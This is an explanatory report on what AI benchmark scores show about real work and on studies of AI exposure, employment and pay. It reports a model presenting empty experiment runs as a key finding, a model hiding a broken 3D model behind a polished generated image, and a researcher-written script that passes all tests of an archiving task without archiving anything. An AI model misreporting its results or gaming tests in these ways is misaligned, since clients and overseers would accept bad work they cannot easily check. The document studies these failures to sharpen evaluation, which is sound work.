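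One failure shows why the missing items can matter more than the others. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these empty results as a key finding about the models. A grader might find the code, data and write-up in order even though the main conclusion was wrong, and a reader who saw only the write-up might not notice the error.

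The test comes from a single small research organisation, so it is weak evidence about other employers. The 65% also excludes a basic charting task, which Hong and colleagues removed because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. Newer models have not changed the overall result. Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard.

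### Checking the work and paying for mistakes

An imperfect system can still save a lot of time if someone checks its work. Let *h* be the hours a worker needs to do a task, *c* the hours needed to check the AI system's attempt, and *p* the share of attempts that are good enough. If the worker redoes every failure from scratch, the average time per task is:

*c* + (1 − *p*) × *h*

An agent can save a worker time without a very high score. It does so on average whenever *c*, the time spent checking an attempt, is less than *p* × *h*, the agent's success rate times the hours the worker would need to do the project alone. The Remote Labor Index's projects average 28.9 hours, so at a success rate of 41.3%, a worker could spend nearly 12 hours checking each attempt and still save time.

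The same success rate could save most of the work time in one occupation and none in another, depending on how many failures go unnoticed and how long they take to fix. Suppose a task takes four hours by hand and half an hour to check, and the system gets it right 80% of the time. If the checker catches every failure and the task is then redone by hand, the average time falls to 1.3 hours. But if the checker misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure takes 200 hours to fix, perhaps because a faulty contract ends in a dispute, the average rises to about 5.2 hours. That is worse than doing the work by hand, even though only 2% of tasks have a missed failure. The example ignores the worker's own mistakes, which also take time to fix.

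The time it takes to check work depends on how the work fails. In Scale Labs' analysis of early attempts, 35.7% of failed projects were incomplete and 17.6% had technical or file problems. A client can spot a missing or corrupt file in a minute. Other failures, such as a house whose design changes between views of the 3D model, take longer to find.

Some bad work also looks good. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, which it had made with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was untextured and badly formed, but only someone who opened it in the right software would have known.

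Having another AI system check the work doesn't yet solve this. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its results matched human verdicts on earlier models. The judge then gave two newer models much higher success rates than human evaluators did: 17.9% versus 6.25% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% versus 8.33% for Claude Opus 4.8. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, which makes it useful for tracking progress, but a firm that relied on it would have accepted a lot of bad work.

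Failed attempts cost money as well as time. In the July tests, the Center allowed up to $150 per project for Claude Fable 5. If every attempt had used the full amount, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the average project's original cost of $633. Actual spending was probably lower, because the Center set the limit so that most projects would finish within it. Scale Labs publishes a "cost savings" figure that counts a failed project as a saving of zero, but a client who paid for the attempt, examined it and then hired a freelancer would have lost money.

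### The parts of the job that remain

A system that did every benchmark task perfectly would still leave some of the job undone, such as the bedside care and client meetings that the test formats exclude. Coordination is easy to overlook in a list of tasks because it often means discovering that two colleagues have made incompatible plans and getting one of them to change.

Suppose a lawyer spends 40% of the week drafting, and AI cuts that time by 90%, even after counting the time spent checking its output. The week's work then takes 36% less time. The lawyer still has to see clients, negotiate and appear in court, so AI has not automated the job. But the same lawyer could handle about 56% more work with the same mix of tasks.

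Mertens and colleagues point out that automation also has to be worth the effort. Their scenarios included the necessary information, but a real firm might first have to connect several old databases, or might find that regulations forbid it to share the data. Such costs are hardest on small firms, which have fewer tasks to spread them over.

### Reasons to take the scores seriously

These gaps are good reasons not to treat a score as the share of a job that AI can automate, but they are much weaker reasons to expect little change, because scores have risen very fast. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from six projects to about 99 in 13 months. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 30.3% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, passed 42.6% of the same tasks. Mertens and colleagues projected in March 2026 that by 2029 AI would complete most text-based tasks at a minimally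 sufficient level 80% to 95% of the time. They called this an upper bound because it assumes that progress continues at its recent pace.

Part of the rise on the Remote Labor Index came from better testing. Brand and Burnham report that the first evaluations gave agents one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The early scores therefore understated what the models could do. Better testing can hardly explain the latest jump, though, because Claude Fable 5.1 scored 17.9% and its successor more than doubled that, presumably under similar conditions.

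Poor tools may still hold scores down. Agents on the Remote Labor Index work on Linux, where Photoshop doesn't run, so they have to use substitutes that many professionals would avoid. APEX-Agents gave models 79 special-purpose tools, many of which repackaged software the models could already use. In GDPval, better prompting and supporting software alone raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points. GPT-6 Astra's drop in Artificial Analysis's version may partly reflect lower effort, since it took 24 steps per task while GPT-5.6 Sol took 45.

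Benchmark grading can also be stricter than a client would be. The Remote Labor Index compares AI output with projects by freelancers who had each worked at least 2,000 hours on Upwork, and GDPval compares it with work by carefully screened experts. An AI system could do worse than these professionals and still do better than the person a client would otherwise have hired, or well enough for a client who would otherwise have gone without the work.

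A job can change long before AI can do all of it. Patwardhan and colleagues find that leading models combined with expert review can take less time and money than experts working alone. Brand and Burnham expect that even AI with near-perfect scores on these benchmarks would change how people work more than it would eliminate whole jobs, with workers spending less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking. Programmers have already made much of this shift. A low score is therefore poor evidence that an occupation will stay as it is.

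### The strongest claim a score supports

Hua and colleagues propose a method for deciding what claims a benchmark score can support. They compare the product the work requires with what the graders check, and look for requirements that nobody checked. If the task or the benchmark's claims include the requirement, they call the omission an "evaluation gap", and the benchmark needs a better check or a more modest claim. If only the wider workplace imposes the requirement, they call it a "scope boundary". The score is then valid for what the benchmark was designed to measure, but it can't support a broader claim.

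One GDPval task has both a scope boundary and an evaluation gap. The system acts as a federal grant manager and produces a tool for assessing the risk posed by grant applicants. In a real agency, someone would also have to approve and archive the tool, but those steps were never part of GDPval's stated scope, so their absence is a scope boundary. The request also requires the tool to work for all types of applicant, but the task's public grading list doesn't check this, which is an evaluation gap. A human expert comparing two versions of the tool might notice if one didn't meet this requirement, so Hua and colleagues consider scores based on the list weaker than scores based on expert comparison.

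A wide evaluation gap can make a pass almost meaningless. One APEX-SWE task is to archive records from a customer support system. Hua and colleagues wrote a script that passed all 14 tests without ever contacting the support system. It uploads a file with headings but no records and reports that it archived zero tickets.

For GDPval as a whole, they would limit claims to "expert-judged deliverable quality on a discrete task". The table applies the same reasoning to the other results.

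| Result | Strongest claim it supports | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro: 74% on GDPval | Experts rated its work at least as good as a professional's in about three of four comparisons on self-contained requests | It can do three-quarters of the work in 44 occupations |
| Claude Fable 5.2: 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index | Its work met the "reasonable client" standard on about two in five of the selected freelance projects | It could replace two in five freelancers |
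| Gemini 4 Carbon: 45.9% on Agents' Last Exam | It fully completed 56 of 122 computer-based workflows, as judged by scripts | A company could leave such workflows to it unsupervised |
| Various models: 72.5% on repair tasks in the MIT FutureTech survey | Workers thought a manager would accept most of the answers to about 24 written scenarios without edits | AI can do most repair work |

Adding another thousand tasks of the same kind wouldn't establish any of the claims in the last column, though they could all be true. Hua and colleagues point to field studies and randomised experiments in workplaces, which measure the whole process, including checking and corrections. The results of such studies apply directly only to the workers and firms studied, so a finding from one call centre would need support from elsewhere before anyone extended it to customer service in general.

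## Do exposure measures predict changes in employment and pay?

In US data up to mid-2026, the number of young workers in occupations with high AI exposure has fallen relative to other occupations, while total employment in the highly exposed occupations has changed little. Economists disagree about how much of that fall AI caused. An exposure score alone could not have predicted either result, because making work cheaper can raise or lower the number of people who do it.

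### Why exposure doesn't settle the direction

Economists often treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, much as O*NET does. In this task model, AI can take over some tasks, which reduces the need for workers, and make workers faster at the tasks they keep. Both changes lower costs, so prices may fall and customers may buy more. AI may also create new tasks, such as checking what AI agents produce.

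Suppose AI cuts the labour needed to translate a page by 20%, and the price of translation also falls by 20%. The effect on employment then depends on the price elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly customers respond to price. If the elasticity is a constant ε:

employment after ÷ employment before = 0.8 × 0.8^(−ε) = 0.8^(1 − ε)

The first 0.8 is the labour needed per page, and 0.8^(−ε) is the growth in the number of pages that customers buy.

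| Elasticity of demand | Pages sold | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Up 12% | Down 11% |
| 1 | Up 25% | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | Up 40% | Up 12% |

The example assumes that competition makes firms pass the whole saving on to customers, that translators' wages and hours stay the same, and that AI creates no new tasks. It also ignores the cost of the AI system and any change in quality. If the price fell by only 10%, perhaps because half the cost of a page is rent and software, employment would fall by about 6% even with an elasticity of 1.5. Employment would grow only if the elasticity exceeded about 2.1.

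An exposure score gives some information about the 20%, but none about the elasticity or the price. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) makes a similar point, and adds that people may stay in a job because customers want human contact or because institutions need someone accountable. Although OpenAI has an interest in forecasting mild effects, this is standard economics, and researchers who find harm to young workers also accept it.

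Policymakers don't always distinguish exposure from changes in employment and pay. *AI Future of Work Evidence Gap*, from the research arm of Cohere, another AI company, describes how the International Monetary Fund and the European Parliament have cited a 2023 estimate that 80% of US workers have tasks exposed to language models. Cohere argues that these uses go beyond what the 2023 paper concluded.

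New tasks are the hardest part of the model to observe. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* points out that standard labour statistics can miss jobs that emerge from new technologies. A study that follows a fixed list of occupations may therefore record the losses in old jobs but put the gains in new ones in an "All Other" category.

### Total employment

Dominski and colleagues compared the rise in AI exposure across 451 US occupations with the change in their employment between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026. The employment data come from the Current Population Survey, which samples about 60,000 households a month. They adjusted for the age, sex, race, education and region of each occupation's workers, in order to compare occupations that have similar workforces but different rises in exposure. They report results per standard deviation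 of the rise in exposure, which is about 12 points out of 100, or roughly the gap between the average office support occupation and the average computing occupation.

Employment fell by about 1.9% for each additional standard deviation of exposure, with a 95% range from a 4.7% fall to a 1% rise. The unemployment rate rose by 0.16 percentage points, which is also too small to distinguish from zero. These results don't rule out a meaningful fall in employment. The most and least exposed quarters of occupations are about 2.6 standard deviations apart, so if the true effect were a 4.7% fall per standard deviation, employment in the most exposed quarter would have fallen about 12% relative to the least exposed quarter.

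Other research also finds little overall change. Dominski and colleagues cite US work by Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab, a 2025 study by Humlum and Vestergaard, and three studies of Nordic administrative records that found little effect even on young workers. Because the same AI systems are available in Nordic countries, the Nordic studies suggest that the technology does not automatically cause a large effect. They are weaker evidence about the US if Nordic firms adopted AI more slowly or find it harder to change their staffing.

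*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Hampole and colleagues that suggests why total employment might stay flat. AI reduced demand for exposed tasks, but workers moved to other tasks and the firms that adopted AI grew, which offset much of the effect on employment.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a more alarming estimate from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research organisation, and the group RAISE US. The US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, but would have about 33.4 million if employment had stayed on its 2005–2019 path, a shortfall of 1.5 million. The researchers say the shortfall comes from employers not hiring workers, rather than laying them off.

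The 1.5 million gap is measured against a trend line, so anything that has slowed office employment since 2019 adds to it. If underlying annual growth had been about 0.7 percentage points lower over seven years, that would account for the whole gap. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. The Burning Glass Institute is less cautious in the report's subtitle, which begins "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers".

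Two other figures from the same report depend less on the trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. That share barely changed in the economy as a whole. The second figure fits the studies of young workers.

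### Young workers

The best-known of those studies is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025). They used monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest US provider of payroll software, covering millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms. From late 2022 to September 2025, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 6% among 22- to 25-year-olds and grew by 6% to 9% among older workers.

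A firm may shrink for many reasons, so the researchers also compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month. If high interest rates lead a bank to cut a tenth of the staff in every job, the cut does not affect this comparison. After this adjustment, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 16% relative to the least exposed. (The figure in the introduction is 15 log points, or about 14%.) Estimates for older age groups were much smaller and not statistically significant.

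The 16% is a difference between a more exposed group and a less exposed one, so it grows if young people find more work in the less exposed group. It doesn't mean that one young worker in six lost a job. According to Borri and colleagues, a 2026 version of the study attributes the pattern mainly to reduced hiring.

Dominski and colleagues find a similar pattern in public data that run nine months longer. For each standard deviation of the rise in exposure, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8%, while the numbers aged 30 to 49 and 50 to 64 hardly changed. Workers under 30 are about a quarter of employment, so their decline alone would lower the total by about 2%. That is almost exactly the estimate for all workers, so a flat total can hide a substantial change for one group.

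Unemployment among these young workers did not rise. This fits a fall in hiring, because the survey assigns unemployed people to their last occupation. For example, a 23-year-old who has never worked in a call centre doesn't appear as an unemployed customer service representative. Dominski and colleagues tried to confirm this by linking each person's interviews from month to month. Fewer young people without a degree went from not working to a job in an exposed occupation, and exits did not rise, although these estimates are noisy.

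Employment in exposed occupations fell most clearly among workers under 30 without a degree, by nearly 10%. The estimate for young graduates, who are the focus of much of the public debate, is a fall of about 3%, with a range that includes both a large fall and a small rise. The number of graduates aged 30 to 49 in these occupations grew by about 4.5%, but graduates' unemployment rate there also rose by about half a percentage point.

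The two studies have different results for programmers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give software developers and customer service representatives as examples of exposed occupations where young employment fell substantially. In the analysis by Dominski and colleagues, computer and mathematical occupations contribute only 2% of the estimate for young workers. Office and administrative support contributes 42%, and customer service representatives alone contribute about a quarter. The studies use different age groups and data, and the household survey has a small sample for any single occupation. In both studies, the overall decline remains when the researchers leave out computer occupations.

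About two-fifths of the estimate comes from occupations whose exposure rose less than average, such as those in healthcare, where employment of young workers held up or grew. Registered nurses contribute as much as customer service representatives to the estimate for young workers without a degree, even though the number of such nurses increased. If healthcare grew for reasons unrelated to AI, that growth would make the effect of exposure look larger.

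### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

Firms hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, interest rates then rose at their fastest pace in decades, and the technology sector began to contract in late 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared. Any of these could have reduced the hiring of young office workers even without AI. A firm that hired too many people can shrink without layoffs by hiring fewer, which particularly affects young people because they are the most likely to be looking for a first job.

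The timing gives this explanation some support. The US job openings rate peaked at 7.5% in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release (Irwin, 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*). Frank and colleagues (2026, discussed in Dominski and colleagues) argue that the market for AI-exposed jobs had started to weaken earlier in 2022.

Remote work is a more specific alternative explanation. Training beginners is harder when colleagues work from home, so firms may prefer experienced staff. Jobs that can be done from home also tend to have high AI exposure. Emanuel and colleagues estimate that remote work explains about two-thirds of the rise in unemployment among young graduates. Lambert and Schindler find that the relationship with AI exposure falls to about zero once they account for remote work. Fairlie and Wu, however, find no rise in unemployment among recent graduates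 up to the summer of 2026. Researchers therefore disagree about whether there was a rise to explain, perhaps because they use different years and definitions of a young graduate.

Dominski and colleagues tested several of these explanations by adding controls or changing the sample. The table shows the estimated change in the number of workers under 30 for a one-standard-deviation larger rise in exposure. The units are log points, which are close to percentages for changes this small.

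| Test | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | −8.2 | −12.0 to −4.4 |
| Without computer and mathematical occupations | −8.5 | −12.4 to −4.5 |
| Adjusted for the mix of industries | −6.6 | −10.8 to −2.3 |
| Adjusted for the change in remote work | −7.6 | −11.5 to −3.7 |
| Adjusted for the level of remote work | −5.7 | −10.9 to −0.4 |
| Adjusted for both | −4.7 | −10.2 to 0.8 |
| Same method, before ChatGPT | −0.7 | −4.7 to 3.3 |

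The slump in technology jobs explains almost none of the decline, and the mix of industries explains about a fifth. Remote work is the strongest alternative explanation in the table. With both adjustments, the estimate falls by more than 40%, and its range includes zero. This could mean that remote work caused much of the decline, or that remote work and AI exposure are so closely correlated that the data can't separate their effects. AI may also have changed how much people work from home, in which case adjusting for remote work would remove part of AI's effect.

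The last row is a placebo test that applies the same method to three-year periods ending between late 2021 and autumn 2022, before ChatGPT existed. A large estimate would suggest that young people were already leaving these occupations for other reasons. The near-zero result is reassuring, but it doesn't fully answer Frank and colleagues' objection, since a downturn that began during 2022 would have had little time to affect a three-year change.

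The size of the main estimate also depends on the most recent data. The estimated fall is 3.2 log points over the three years ending in the last quarter of 2025, and 8.2 over the three years ending one quarter later. AI agents were spreading at work around then, which could explain the jump. But each figure has a margin of error of more than five points, so chance could explain much of it too.

Hiring has since picked up. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, reported that job postings on Indeed were higher than a year earlier for the first time in almost four years. Professional and business services accounted for about 70,000 of the 165,000 jobs the US added in October, according to Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026). Irwin reports that finance and professional services also led a rise in job openings that month,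 although the overall hiring rate stayed flat.

A recovery in these fields while AI systems keep improving suggests that the earlier weakness was at least partly cyclical. But the recovery is weak evidence about young workers, because neither figure separates them from experienced ones. The professional and business services industry group also includes security guards and cleaners as well as lawyers and consultants.

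### Firms that investors link to AI agents

Two banks can employ the same mix of occupations, and so have the same exposure score, while only one reorganises its work around AI. Borri and colleagues therefore measured exposure by firm, using share prices and data from OpenRouter, a service through which millions of users reach hundreds of AI models. They counted the tokens (the units of text that models process) in responses that ended with the model calling an outside tool, such as a database. Growth in these tokens is their weekly measure of growth in the use of AI agents.

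The researchers estimated how each listed company's share price moved with growth in agent use over 26 weeks, after accounting for the overall stock market. A company has high exposure if its shares tend to do better in weeks when agent use grows faster, so high exposure is, if anything, good for shareholders. The researchers matched 1,784 companies with 34.8 million job postings and compared firms in the same industry.

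Firms whose exposure was one standard deviation higher had 2.1% lower growth in job postings over the next six months and 3.2% lower growth over nine. To check whether a decline was already under way, the researchers held each firm's exposure at its level just before the September 2025 release of Anthropic's Claude Code 2.0. Exposure had no clear relationship with posting growth before the release. In the six months after it, growth was 4.7% lower for each additional standard deviation of exposure.

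The details fit the task model fairly well. Postings for non-senior jobs fell by about 4.5%, while the fall for senior jobs was not statistically significant. Postings that expected applicants to use AI tools hardly changed, while the others fell by 5.2%. One would expect this pattern if agents replaced some junior work and firms still wanted people to direct the agents.

But the measure of exposure is indirect. Share prices react to many kinds of news, and 26 weeks is a short time to isolate one of them. Tool-using responses made up less than a tenth of OpenRouter's tokens in most months before the Claude Code release, so the event study ranks firms by how their shares moved with a fairly small and volatile series. Borri and colleagues did find that firms with higher exposure were later more likely to mention AI agents in official filings, but only by 1.4 percentage points per standard deviation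 of exposure. The results also cover only listed companies, and a firm can post fewer jobs without employing fewer people.

### Freelance work

Freelance marketplaces should show effects early, since a client who starts using AI can stop posting jobs. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes a study of 1.4 million listings from July 2021 to July 2023. After ChatGPT's launch, postings for work that seemed easy to automate, including some writing and coding, fell by 21% on average relative to manual-intensive work. Models were far weaker then than they are today, so the figure is out of date as a measure of what AI can replace.

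OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork from November 2026, is more positive, reporting larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the figures. Within the same type of work and month, AI-related postings had fixed-price budgets about 52% higher than other postings. AI-related hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours in the first 90 days, but their posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher.

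Most of the difference in budgets may therefore come from more hours rather than higher rates. Working 41% more hours at a 1.5% higher rate would raise a bill by 43%, though the two kinds of contract come from different samples. The comparison is also weak evidence about displacement. It sets AI-related projects against other projects and doesn't follow freelancers in exposed occupations over time, so the 52% figure would not reflect a translator losing half their clients to ChatGPT.

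OpenAI sells AI and Upwork runs a freelance marketplace, so both gain if people believe that AI creates work. They are also business partners. HRTech Cube's *Upwork’s Work Marketplace Comes to ChatGPT* reports that users can look for freelancers from inside ChatGPT, and that the companies offer AI training and certificates together. These interests are a reason to look at the flat hourly rate as well as the headline about budgets, though they don't make the figures wrong.

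### Pay

Studies have found much less evidence of changes in pay than in employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in salary trends by age or exposure, and Borri and colleagues find no fall in the pay advertised in job postings. Employers rarely cut the wages of existing staff, so a drop in demand for workers may affect hiring long before it affects pay.

Average pay can also rise because an occupation loses some of its lowest-paid workers. Suppose an occupation has ten juniors who earn $20 an hour and ten seniors who earn $40, for an average of $30. If two juniors leave and aren't replaced, the average rises to about $31.10, although nobody got a raise. Dominski and colleagues find a similar pattern. Average hourly earnings rose by about 2% per standard deviation of the rise in exposure, but the change was close to zero when they compared workers with the same characteristics.

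The employer survey that supplies most pay figures by occupation is a poor source for tracking annual changes. Its estimates for consecutive years share four of their six rounds of responses. If all six rounds counted equally and the older ones were not adjusted, a 6% drop in an occupation's pay just before the newest round would lower the published average by only 1%. A researcher who compared annual pay growth with exposure could miss a real change, or mistake a change in the mix of responding employers for an effect of AI.

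Freelance rates adjust faster than employees' pay. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to early 2026, which suggests that AI makes experienced and less experienced workers more interchangeable, so skilled freelancers may lose part of their advantage. In ordinary employment, by contrast, experienced workers have so far fared best. This might be because clients can easily switch between freelancers, whereas a firm's senior staff also know its customers and systems.

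### How the choice of measure and category matters

The decline among young workers appears with more than one exposure score. Dominski and colleagues rated exposure using AI models from 2026, whose training data might have included evidence of which jobs were already shrinking. They therefore repeated the estimate with two measures from early 2023, the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues and an index by Felten and colleagues. The estimated fall was 10.3 log points with the Eloundou ratings, 9.2 with the Felten index, and 8.2 with their own score.

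The kind of exposure matters more than the amount. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of Claude conversations to separate occupations where people mostly delegate tasks to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Employment of young workers fell where people mostly delegated and grew where they mostly worked with AI. An exposure score that combines both kinds of use could show almost no effect on employment even if each kind had a large one.

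Borri and colleagues report that occupational scores, including those by Webb, Anthropic, and Eloundou and colleagues, have little power to predict changes in a firm's job postings. This doesn't contradict the studies of young workers, because an occupational score may help show that customer service is shrinking relative to nursing without showing which insurer will hire fewer representatives.

A single figure for highly exposed occupations can hide opposite trends. Dominski and colleagues cite earlier work by Chandar, who found that, up to early 2025, the most exposed quarter of occupations included both growing and shrinking ones. Those with many graduates, such as software development, grew, while those with few, such as customer service, shrank.

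When Dominski and colleagues compared occupations only with others in the same job family, the decline among young workers was 9.7 log points, slightly larger than before. This is good evidence that the result isn't just a contrast between office and manual work. But the estimate became less precise, with a wider range of 3.3 to 16.1 points, because most of the variation in exposure lies between families.

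### Benchmark results as predictors

None of these studies uses benchmark coverage, or scores from an occupational benchmark such as GDPval, to predict employment or pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention GDPval and SWE-bench, but only as evidence that AI has improved. The closest measure is the index by Felten and colleagues, which Dominski and colleagues describe as drawing on progress on AI benchmarks. It gives every occupation a score without testing AI systems on that occupation's tasks. Its estimate of 9.2 log points shows that general benchmark progress, combined with a description of each job, can help predict where young workers' employment falls, but not that a system's score on an occupation's own tasks would do so.

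Coverage would probably be a poor predictor. Benchmarks concentrate on computing, which accounts for 2% of the decline that Dominski and colleagues measure. Office and administrative support accounts for far more, and includes jobs such as legal secretary that benchmarks hardly test. Coverage can also rise because somebody published a new set of tasks, which doesn't give employers a reason to hire fewer people.

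Benchmark scores are more promising, because they measure whether AI can do the work. But GDPval covers only 44 occupations, with five public tasks in each, so most differences between occupations' scores would be noise. A study would also need a comparison group of occupations that AI has barely affected, and those are mostly physical jobs with no benchmark scores.
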